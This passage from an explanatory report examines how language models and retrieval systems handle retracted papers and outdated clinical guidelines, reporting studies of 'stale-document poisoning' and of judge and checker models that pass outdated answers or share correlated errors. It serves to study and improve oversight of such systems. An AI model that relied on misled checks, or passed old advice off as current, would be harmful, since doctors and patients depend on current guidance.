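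The models could not tell from the papers' contents which ones deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 58% to 100%, depending on the model and journal. A model that answers "yes" for nearly every paper does not help readers identify the unsound ones.

An earlier study was closer to ordinary use because it did not ask about retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or questioned articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* adds that most of the articles received high marks for quality.

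### Research assistants that search online

An assistant with access to the web or a catalogue could check each paper's status before using it. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested whether four such tools did so. It asked them questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Consensus used 18 of the papers in its answers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch's database. In August, it cited only five of the same papers.

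The improvement suggests that missing data was a large part of the problem, though probably not all of it. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers OpenAlex marks as retracted, yet it had used five retracted papers. Its index may have lagged behind the catalogue, or the catalogue may have lacked those retractions at the time. Twenty-one papers are too few to rank the tools reliably, and the companies may have changed the tools since.

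General chatbots have also used retracted papers in their answers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles.

Librarians who tested the research tools got mixed results. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library at MSK, a cancer hospital in New York, reports that SciSpace, Consensus and Elicit handled retracted papers inconsistently. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes having to search very hard before SciSpace, Elicit and scite would use a retracted article. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers very low, and suggests that excluding such papers altogether, as Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant do, might be better.

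Complete exclusion has a cost, because a user may want to know what a retracted paper claimed or why the journal withdrew it. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that allows for such questions:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all papers cited as support)

An answer loses no points for citing a retracted paper if it explains the retraction. If one of an answer's ten supporting citations is to a retracted paper and the answer gives no warning, it scores 0.9. Retracted papers are a small part of the literature, so most answers will score close to 1, and the measure is useful mainly on topics with many retractions. It also gives every citation the same weight, so an answer whose main claim depends entirely on a retracted trial would still score 0.9 if it cited nine sound papers for background.

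## What language models do with outdated documents

The models in Thelwall's tests rarely recognised a retraction unless the article's title announced it. An old guideline usually contains no such announcement. If one stays in a hospital's corpus, the language model might still avoid presenting its advice as current, either because the model learned the newer advice in training or because the document's old date makes it cautious. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models do this unreliably, and that common methods of keeping answers faithful to the documents make them less likely to do it.

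### One old document against a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies. Each reversal comes with a question, the currently correct answer, the previously correct answer, and a short document supporting each answer.

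The researchers first asked a model the question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated document in its input. They call an answer poisoned if it was correct the first time and wrong the second, so

poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were correct without a document

This measure counts only the errors that retrieval caused, so it excludes cases where the model never learned the newer advice and would have given the old answer with or without the document.

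Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), answered the medical questions with four prompt wordings. The neutral wording gave only the document's year and its recommendation. Another added a "most current" label, a third added an instruction to use the document and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", and the last added both.

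| Wording around the outdated document | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label | 61% | 34% |
| Year and instruction to follow | 75% | 66% |
| Label and instruction to follow | 76% | 66% |

Under the neutral wording, one outdated line overturned about a third of the correct answers. Adding the instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. The samples are small, with 51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama, but a 19-to-0 result is very unlikely to be chance.

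When the researchers supplied the up-to-date document for each medical question, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes, and no correct answer became wrong. The models also followed outdated documents most of the time.

With both the label and the instruction, four open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters lost 66% to 91% of their correct answers in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software.

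Ahmed and colleagues also tested the April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without documents, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. Adding one outdated document per question overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, two of 18 in software and two of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small to support firm conclusions about those fields. This test appears to have used the instruction to follow the document, so the 89% is best compared with the bottom row of the table.

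The documents in these experiments were single sentences. A real guideline might contain a warning, as the 2025 US guideline did when it called the best length of beta-blocker treatment unclear, but it also contains trial results and references that make old advice more convincing. A full document could therefore make a model either more or less likely to rely on outdated advice. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges on 185 of 200.

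Some labels are also open to dispute. Among the recommendations that issuers have withdrawn or narrowed, the paper's introduction lists routine beta-blockers for patients whose heart function is preserved after a heart attack. But the 2025 US guideline still advises starting them, so a model that followed an older document on this point would not clearly be wrong.

### Why a date on the document is not enough

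A second experiment kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question. Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. A model received the same old document, the same question and the same two possible answers twice, with one question date before the change and one after it. The old answer was right the first time and wrong the second. The researchers calculated

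applicability gap = share of old answers before the change − share of old answers after it

A gap of 1 means the model switched every time, and a gap of 0 means the question's date made no difference. One version of the test gave the model only the dates of the document and the question. Two others also stated when the document stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
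|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made the switch for six and seven of the 50 reversals with dates alone, and for 47 or more with a stated end date.

Missing information partly explains the dates-only result. Knowing that a document is from 2015 and a question is from 2024 isn't enough to determine whether the advice changed in between, and old advice is often still right. To switch at the correct point, the model would have to supply the date of the change from memory. When the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

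The models' internal computations fit this explanation. For each large model, the team took up to 20 questions on which it switched correctly. They ran the version with the later question date, but replaced the model's internal values at that date with values from the earlier version. The model's preference moved most of the way back to the old answer. Replacing the values at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components responsible also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models seem to judge validity using a general ability to compare.

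Language models are poor at matching medical advice to the period when it applied. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* reports a test of 721 multiple-choice questions, each built from a difference between an older guideline and its successor. The options were the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". On questions about current advice, GPT-5 chose the old advice 15% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 25%. On questions about the earlier guideline, accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its level for current advice.

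The same researchers then took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked the models whether the old and new recommendations applied in each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 1.8%, while those of the three smaller models never did. In 78% of cases, GPT-5's answers formed no recognisable pattern. The test is strict, because one stray answer among 54 could spoil a pattern, but the results suggest that a model can't be relied on to supply a missing end date from memory.

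A model may repeat a document's contents even when it labels the document superseded. Ahmed and colleagues had the two small models classify each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents superseded. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided. But Llama also labelled 39 of the 87 up-to-date documents superseded, so its labels are weak evidence that it had detected which documents were outdated. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated documents uncertain and only one superseded.

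A model that responds to dates can still go wrong when the dates are misleading. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four Qwen3 models a current entry from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that put a meeting in Room B, and an old note that put it in Room A. The three larger models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ignored the old note in its plain form. In the most misleading version, where the note looked newer than the entry, the largest model followed the note every time. Dating the note one day later than the entry was enough to cause this change. A hospital could cause the same error by recording an old edition's upload date as the document's date.

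### Old and new passages together

If a hospital keeps old editions, a search will often retrieve an old passage and its replacement together. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied this problem using monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. They turned the facts that changed between copies into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer, and tested three open models on 10,000 of them. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date of each passage, and instructed the model to prioritize the newest information.

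A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. With the current passage and six irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 88.0 out of 100. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered the score to 63.9 and raised the share of wrong answers from 4.6% to 15.9%. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller, artificial test. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one worsened both models' answers, and every answer that became wrong gave the obsolete value.

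The order of the passages also had large and opposite effects on different models. Given only one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.9 with the newer one first and 61.0 with the older one first. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.8 with the newer one first and 61.5 with the older one first. A developer who sorted passages by date to suit one model could therefore get much worse answers after switching to another.

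The models gave wrong answers more often when the search found only the outdated passage than when it found nothing useful, in which case they frequently said they didn't know. An outdated guideline in a corpus can therefore do more harm than a missing one.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which of the two passages was current. When Llama-3.1-70B classified both passages correctly, 4% of its answers were wrong. When it identified the old passage as outdated but did not recognise the new one as current, 36% were wrong, and when it misclassified both, 73% were wrong. Difficult questions may cause both misclassifications and wrong answers, so these figures don't prove that better classification would fix the answers.

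This Wikipedia test is easier than real searching in one respect. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that nearly all its misleading passages are older than the correct one, so picking the newest passage would work. Real search results also include newer pages that answer a slightly different question, and pages that are wrong.

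Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested models on a harder mixture, with one correct document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. They used invented facts about companies so that no model could know them from training. Only the date showed that a document was outdated. Three small models answered between 11% and 18% of the questions correctly when given five documents, and between 7% and 11% when given ten. A method the researchers designed for the problem raised the best result to 21%.

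One remedy is to rank old passages lower before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that scores each document by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and the last term is 1 if the text explicitly mentions supersession and 0 otherwise. Suppose an old passage has a similarity of 0.82 and a recency of 0.5, while its replacement has 0.80 and 0.9, and neither mentions supersession. A search by similarity alone would rank the old passage first. The re-ranker scores the old passage 0.66 and its replacement 0.85, so the replacement ranks first.

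The index contained one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, re-ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points:

| Field and model | Similarity search | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

Three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but the poisoning rate stayed above 50% in every row. When the documents had no dates, the results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which made it worse than having no re-ranker.

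Ranking by recency can also push current documents out of the results. In the Wikipedia test, scoring older documents lower cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current document there from 87% to 70%.

### Recognising a change and applying it

Updates to clinical advice often change the conditions under which it applies, and these are harder to carry over than a single fact. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes between successive guideline editions. A model received the earlier recommendation, along with evidence from the updated guideline, and had to produce the current recommendation. Each response was judged separately on whether it recognised the change, whether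 it was clinically correct, and whether it fully incorporated the revised guidance.

If an answer reported the EAU's 2026 advice to give durvalumab before bladder surgery but left out the chemotherapy and the treatment after surgery, it would recognise the change without fully incorporating it.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
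| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognised almost every change but still left something out or got something wrong in more than a fifth of its responses. Full incorporation is a strict standard, and falling short of it doesn't always endanger a patient. Two clinicians assessed 300 responses, mostly from Qwen3-4B's main test, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. Clinical correctness matters more for patients, and GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically incorrect in about one in twelve responses, even with the new evidence provided.

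Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses retained outdated content. This happened most often when the issuer had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) and least often when it had added a new one (3.0%). Most of the shortfall came from other errors, typically omitting a condition, misstating the strength of the recommendation or applying it to the wrong patients.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the earlier recommendation. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of responses, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be due to chance. A model that omits a condition probably needs a different remedy from one that follows the old text.

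GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the responses, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's responses, the difference between recognition and full incorporation was 31.4 percentage points, close to GPT-5's 32.3. The results in the table also apply only when somebody has already found the right new guideline and placed it next to the old one. They don't show how the models would respond to an old edition alone, which is what the doctor's system retrieves in the sacituzumab govitecan example.

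### Agents that search for newer guidance

A model with search tools could itself look for the new edition. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* tests this with two systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that let a model search medical databases and other sources.

| Model and tools | Accuracy on current guidance | Accuracy on earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
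| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The effects of searching ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 14.14. Searching helped most on questions about earlier guidelines, where the models had the most room to improve. On questions about current guidance, it improved GPT-5's results with one set of tools and worsened them with the other.

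In one failure that the researchers examined closely, the agent found the right guideline, but a general web search then added other documents that may have disagreed with it, and the model gave the wrong answer. One case can't show what usually causes such failures, but Hu and colleagues found the same problem in a systematic test of general questions about fast-changing facts. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of them correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%.

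To find out why the two best models failed, Hu and colleagues reran each failed question with only the documents that contained the answer. If the model then succeeded, they put the other search results back, and if it failed again, they attributed the original failure to distraction by those results. Distraction was the main cause of failure, ahead of searches that missed the evidence. The accuracy figures are probably lower than users would see in practice, because the makers of one of the three question sets refined its questions until leading models failed.

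A model with search can therefore learn about changes made after its training, but it still has to choose among the documents it finds. An agent that found both the 2024 and the 2026 EAU editions would be in much the same position as the models in the Wikipedia test.

### How grounding instructions can increase the harm

Developers of RAG systems often tell the model to rely on the retrieved documents, as Lewis, Thio and colleagues did with the NICE guidelines. This is reasonable when the documents are current, but when a document is outdated, following the rule requires the model to ignore any newer advice it has learned.

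In the medical experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, instructing the models to follow the document raised the number of correct answers lost from 19 to 38 for Qwen and from 16 to 35 for Llama. Even asking Llama to "consider" a document labelled "most current" raised its poisoning rate from 34% to 45%. The label and the instruction together raised Llama's rate from 15% to 42% on platform policy, but only from 17% to 20% in law.

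A developer can also make a model rely more on its documents by changing how it selects each word. One method, AdaCAD, compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text, and gives extra weight to words the text makes more likely. The more the two predictions differ, the more weight it adds. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests this on questions the model could answer correctly without any text. When the supplied text was wrong, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% when the model read the text normally. The two predictions differ most when the text contradicts what the model learned, so AdaCAD favours the text most strongly in those cases.

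Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term context compliance for answers that follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. In a deliberate worst-case test, they inserted common misconceptions into the text, and an ordinary RAG system answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. Both studies used text that was wrong, not merely old. An outdated guideline might mislead a model even more easily, because it was once correct and reads like an official document.

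In the sacituzumab govitecan example, a model that learned the newer advice in training might give the doctor the current answer if it were asked without the document. With the 2024 edition in its input and an instruction to rely on it, the model is more likely to give the old answer. The grounding check then passes the old answer and would have blocked the current one. The instruction and the check were meant to protect the patient, but together they keep the model's newer knowledge from reaching the doctor.

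The developer may not notice a problem, because support scores rise and the check blocks fewer replies as the model follows the documents more closely. A team that tuned its prompt for the highest support score would tend to choose the wording that makes outdated documents most harmful.

The team could instead ask the checking model whether the cited document still applies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 48 technical standards for the internet that had been replaced by newer ones. Each checking model received an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some tests, it also received a line from a record of replacements. When that record was correct, four models caught all or nearly all of the 48 outdated citations.

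The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each model caught with no record, with the faulty record, and with the faulty record plus a warning that it might be incomplete.

| Checking model | No record | Faulty record | Faulty record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
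| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Three of the models could spot most replacements by comparing the two texts, but they missed many of them when given an official-looking statement that the old standard was in force. With the warning, those three again caught most of the replacements they had missed, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. These checkers were given the newer document, whereas a hospital's check that receives only the 2024 edition has nothing to compare it with.

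### Would stronger models solve the problem?

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so better ones might not have this problem. They clearly do better on some tasks. In the fixed-text test, the large models used a stated end date almost perfectly, while the small ones often failed. Stronger models also know more recent advice to begin with. When Ahmed and colleagues tested models on recent medical reversals without any documents, Llama-3.1-8B was 64% accurate, GPT-4o 76% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89%.

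GPT-5.5 could answer nearly all the medical questions correctly, but it got 89% of those wrong when given a single outdated document. Among the open models, size had no consistent effect. The large versions had higher poisoning rates than the small ones in medicine (85% versus 76% for Qwen, 91% versus 66% for Llama) but lower rates in software (25% versus 35% for Qwen, 17% versus 29% for Llama).

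GPT-5.5's result is partly due to how well it follows instructions. If a model is instructed to follow the document whenever it conflicts with prior knowledge, a model that follows instructions well will do so. This failure could therefore become more common as models get better at following instructions, unless developers also change the instructions. A prompt could ask the model to report what the document recommends and mention any newer advice it has learned. Answers in the experiment could be two or three sentences long, which leaves room for such a warning.

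Greater capability has brought smaller gains on the harder parts of the task. Within the GPT-5.6 family, full incorporation of revised guidance rose only from 75.9% for Luna to 77.9% for Sol. Zeng and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from the same family and found no statistically significant narrowing in the gap between recognition and full incorporation in any comparison.

None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better. Their later knowledge cutoffs will also help with older changes, such as the EAU's removal of sacituzumab govitecan.

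A model's training data doesn't include changes made after its cutoff. The poisoning rate excludes questions about these changes because it counts only questions the model could answer correctly on its own. The share of outdated answers in a working system could therefore be higher than the experiments suggest. Without a search tool or a stated end date, even an excellent model can only tell the doctor which edition it used and how old that edition is.

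## What a passed check is worth as the documents age

Suppose a doctor knows that an answer passed the grounding check and that the recommendation behind it is three years old. A small model can roughly estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The estimate is only an illustration, because the model combines the error rates of checking programs with how quickly Spanish guidelines go out of date, and no hospital has exactly that combination.

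### The formula

Let g be the chance that an answer which passed the check really has the documents' support, and let v(t) be the chance that a recommendation of age t still holds. Count an answer as wrong if it is unsupported or outdated. If the two failures are independent, so that one is no more likely when the other occurs, then

chance of a correct answer = g × v(t)

Some answers combine several recommendations, for example when a patient has both diabetes and heart failure, and are right only if all of them hold. With k recommendations that expire independently, the formula becomes

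chance of a correct answer = g × v(t)^k

The value of g depends on the checker and on how often the system writes unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran two commercial models as checkers on 29,320 claims that people had labelled. Averaged over eleven datasets, each model passed about 89% of the supported claims and flagged about 67% of the unsupported ones. Suppose that 92 of every 100 claims a system writes are supported, as in the largest of those datasets. The checker passes about 82 supported claims and between two and three unsupported ones, so g is about 0.97. If only 60 in 100 were supported, g would fall to about 0.80.

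Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured g directly and called it verified precision. They tested 495 claims, 60% of which were supported. Verified precision was 84.1% for Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict without writing any text, and 88.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Accepting only Jev's most confident verdicts raised its verified precision to 97.1% but left almost two-thirds of the claims undecided. So a g of 0.97 suits a system that rarely makes unsupported claims.

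For v, the Spanish cohort gives 0.813 three years after the literature search:

one recommendation: 0.97 × 0.813 ≈ 0.79

three recommendations: 0.97 × 0.813³ ≈ 0.52

| Years since the literature search | Recommendations still valid | Correct answers, one recommendation | Correct answers, three recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 89% | 76% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 83% | 61% |
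| 3 | 81.3% | 79% | 52% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 75% | 46% |

A check that made no mistakes would raise g to 1, but it would raise the three-year figure for one recommendation only to 81%. Almost 19 of the 21 wrong answers in every 100 are based on outdated recommendations, so a better checker can't remove them.

Unsupported claims are the main source of error only while the evidence is very recent. If the 8% loss in the first year were spread evenly over the year, outdated advice would cause more errors than unsupported claims after about four and a half months. Guidelines often come out a year or more after the literature search, so on these figures outdated advice may already be the larger problem when they are published.

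The formula's estimate is slightly low because it counts every unsupported answer as wrong. Some are right, as trastuzumab deruxtecan was when the corpus held only the 2024 EAU edition. But only 3% of the answers that pass are unsupported, so correcting for this would add at most three percentage points.

### Does an update make the old answer wrong?

A more serious objection is that the 79% treats every recommendation in need of an update as wrong. In the Spanish sample, 25 of the 113 recommendations needed updating, but only one changed direction. Over the whole follow-up of about four years, the two counts give very different results:

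| What counts as outdated | Still valid | Correct answers, one recommendation | Correct answers, three recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed updating | 88 of 113 (77.9%) | 76% | 46% |
| Changed direction | 112 of 113 (99.1%) | 96% | 94% |

One reversal is too few to establish a rate. The sample is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, which would lower the 96% to about 92%.

Most of the range comes from what an answer asserts. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug on weak evidence, and a large new trial confirms that the drug works. The recommendation needs updating, and an answer that calls the evidence weak is now wrong, but one that only tells the doctor to offer the drug is still right. If the trial instead showed that a newer drug worked better, the old advice might still be acceptable, but it would be a poor answer to a doctor who asked for the best treatment.

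A true reversal makes the old answer wrong by any definition. In 2003 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended antibiotics before certain procedures for patients at high risk of infection of the heart lining. Gholami and colleagues record that by 2008 it no longer recommended antibiotics solely to prevent this infection.

The US cardiology guidelines suggest a value between the two extremes. By the next edition, the societies had downgraded or reversed 9.2% of the strong recommendations that Neuman and colleagues examined, and omitted another 10.8%. The value is 0.97 × 0.908, or 88%, if only the downgrades and reversals count as wrong, and 78% if the omissions do too. Neither figure is specific to documents of a particular age.

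For a doctor choosing a treatment, both ends of the Spanish range are misleading. The 76% figure reflects changes in the quality of the evidence that would not alter the prescription. The 96% figure is too high because a count of reversals can miss a drug that the issuer dropped, as the EAU did with sacituzumab govitecan.

### When failures come together

Whether g and v are independent matters very little. With 3% of passed answers unsupported and 18.7% resting on outdated recommendations, the share of wrong answers is smallest when every unsupported answer is also outdated, and largest when the two groups don't overlap. The share of correct answers is therefore between 78% and 81%.

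The formula also assumes that outdated recommendations are as common among passed answers as in the corpus. If a model often gave newer advice than the stored text, the check would block many of those answers, and a smaller share of the passed answers would be outdated. But the models Ahmed and colleagues tested usually followed an outdated medical document when told to, so this effect is probably small in systems that give that instruction.

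Dependence between recommendations matters much more. If the three recommendations behind an answer always expired together, the answer's reliability would be 79%, the same as for a single recommendation, instead of 52%. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that three of the 25 expired Spanish recommendations were on depression, eight on childhood obesity, seven on prostate cancer and seven on stroke prevention, so the losses did not come from one burst of research on one disease. An answer that draws on three different guidelines is therefore probably nearer to 52%, while one that draws on three recommendations about the same drug could be nearer to 79%.

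Doctors also don't ask about every recommendation equally often. The v in the formula should be an average weighted by questions:

v = sum over topics of (share of questions on the topic × share of its recommendations still valid)

In an invented corpus, a tenth of the recommendations concern fast-changing treatments. After three years, half of these are still valid, as are 84.8% of the rest, so 81.3% of the whole corpus is still valid, which matches the Spanish figure. If a third of the questions concern the fast-changing treatments, the weighted v is 73%, and the share of correct answers is 71% instead of 79%.

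There is some reason to expect this kind of clustering. In *MedArena* (2026), about a third of clinicians' queries to language models were about treatment and guidelines. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) sorted 620 physicians' questions into eleven themes, and drug treatment and toxicity was the most common. Treatment advice can change quickly, as McFarlane and colleagues found in NICE's COVID-19 guidelines. But many treatment questions are about drugs whose use has been settled for decades, so the size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain.

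### Why a second check does not help

If 21 in 100 of a hospital's answers are wrong, adding a second checker would raise the share of correct answers only from 79% to 80%, even if the two checkers made their mistakes independently. An outdated answer that matches its passage is supported, so a second checker reading the same passage should pass it too. The second checker would have to catch 67% of all the wrong answers to reduce them to seven, but it can catch only the few unsupported ones that the first checker missed.

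Adding more checkers helps only up to a limit, which Dietrich and List (2002) proved for juries in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. Under Condorcet's classical jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List changed one assumption, so that the truth produces a body of evidence and the jurors see only that evidence. They may interpret it differently, but each is more likely than not to reach the best interpretation. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that interpretation, so the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, a larger jury may be misled as easily as a smaller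 one.

If the checkers are the jurors and the corpus is the evidence, the limit on their accuracy is v. Even if they read three-year-old recommendations as well as anyone could, they would be right only 81% of the time, however many checkers there were.

In practice, they would approach even that limit slowly, because checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims in Do Rosario and Atef's test, and GPT-6 Astra also passed 24 of those 46. GPT-6 Astra caught 86% of all the unsupported claims but only 48% of those Jev missed.

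Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task at the heart of a grounding check, deciding whether one text entails another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information, using

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent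 judges.

A hospital could reduce these shared mistakes by choosing more varied models, but every model would still read the same outdated guideline. The 81% limit applies only while the checkers' verdicts depend on the corpus alone. A checker that also drew on its training could do better, but its memory may have the same gaps as the writing model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. Checking the issuer's website is a more dependable way to get outside information.

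### Why the scores stay flat

Companies that run such systems often track them on a dashboard, which might include the average grounding score for each week. Suppose a hospital loads its corpus once and never updates it. If the questions and the model stay much the same, the passages, answers and scores will too. The average grounding score stays at about 97% every year, while the share of correct answers falls from 97% to 89%, 83%, 79% and 75%, as in the earlier table.

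The NICE system built by Lewis, Thio and colleagues should still score close to 99.5% for faithfulness on the same test in July 2028 if it keeps using its July 2025 copy of the guidelines. But if every recommendation had been current when downloaded and then gone out of date at the Spanish rate, about 81% of answers based on a single recommendation would still be correct by then.

Grounding scores can also stay nearly the same when the retrieved text changes. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several search methods and found average faithfulness between 0.893 and 0.902 for all of them. With no documents, the score rose to 0.978, because the scoring tool looked only for contradictions and an empty source cannot contradict anything. Google's and AWS's checks require positive support, so they should not fail in this way. But an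 old guideline still supports old advice, so their scores would not fall as the guideline aged.

A fall in the score can even be a good sign. If the hospital switches to a model with a later knowledge cutoff, the score may drop because some answers now contain newer advice than the corpus does.

### A measurement that would show the fall

To see the decline, someone has to compare answers with a source outside the corpus. A hospital could do this every few months:

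1. Draw a random sample of the questions that doctors actually asked, including those whose answers the check blocked.
2. Have a reviewer find the advice that was in force on the date of each question, using the issuer's website and without seeing the stored passage.
3. Record separately whether the passages supported the system's answer and whether the answer was current. For each outdated answer, record whether the issuer had reversed the advice, weakened it, dropped it or added something to it.
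4. Plot support and currency as two lines over time, and plot currency again by the age of the recommendation.

The hospital can use the plot by age to make its own estimate of v(t), weighted by what its doctors ask. The categories for outdated answers show whether its errors are closer to the "needed updating" or the "changed direction" end of the range. The blocked answers show how often the check withheld current advice.

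With 400 answers, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. With 200, the margin is almost six points, so comparing two samples of that size could easily miss the six-point fall between the first and second years in the table.

Repeating a fixed list of test questions would take less work, but the reviewer would have to update the answer key each time, because keys go out of date too, as Jiang and colleagues found. A language model could do some of the reviewing if people check a sample of its verdicts against the issuer's pages.

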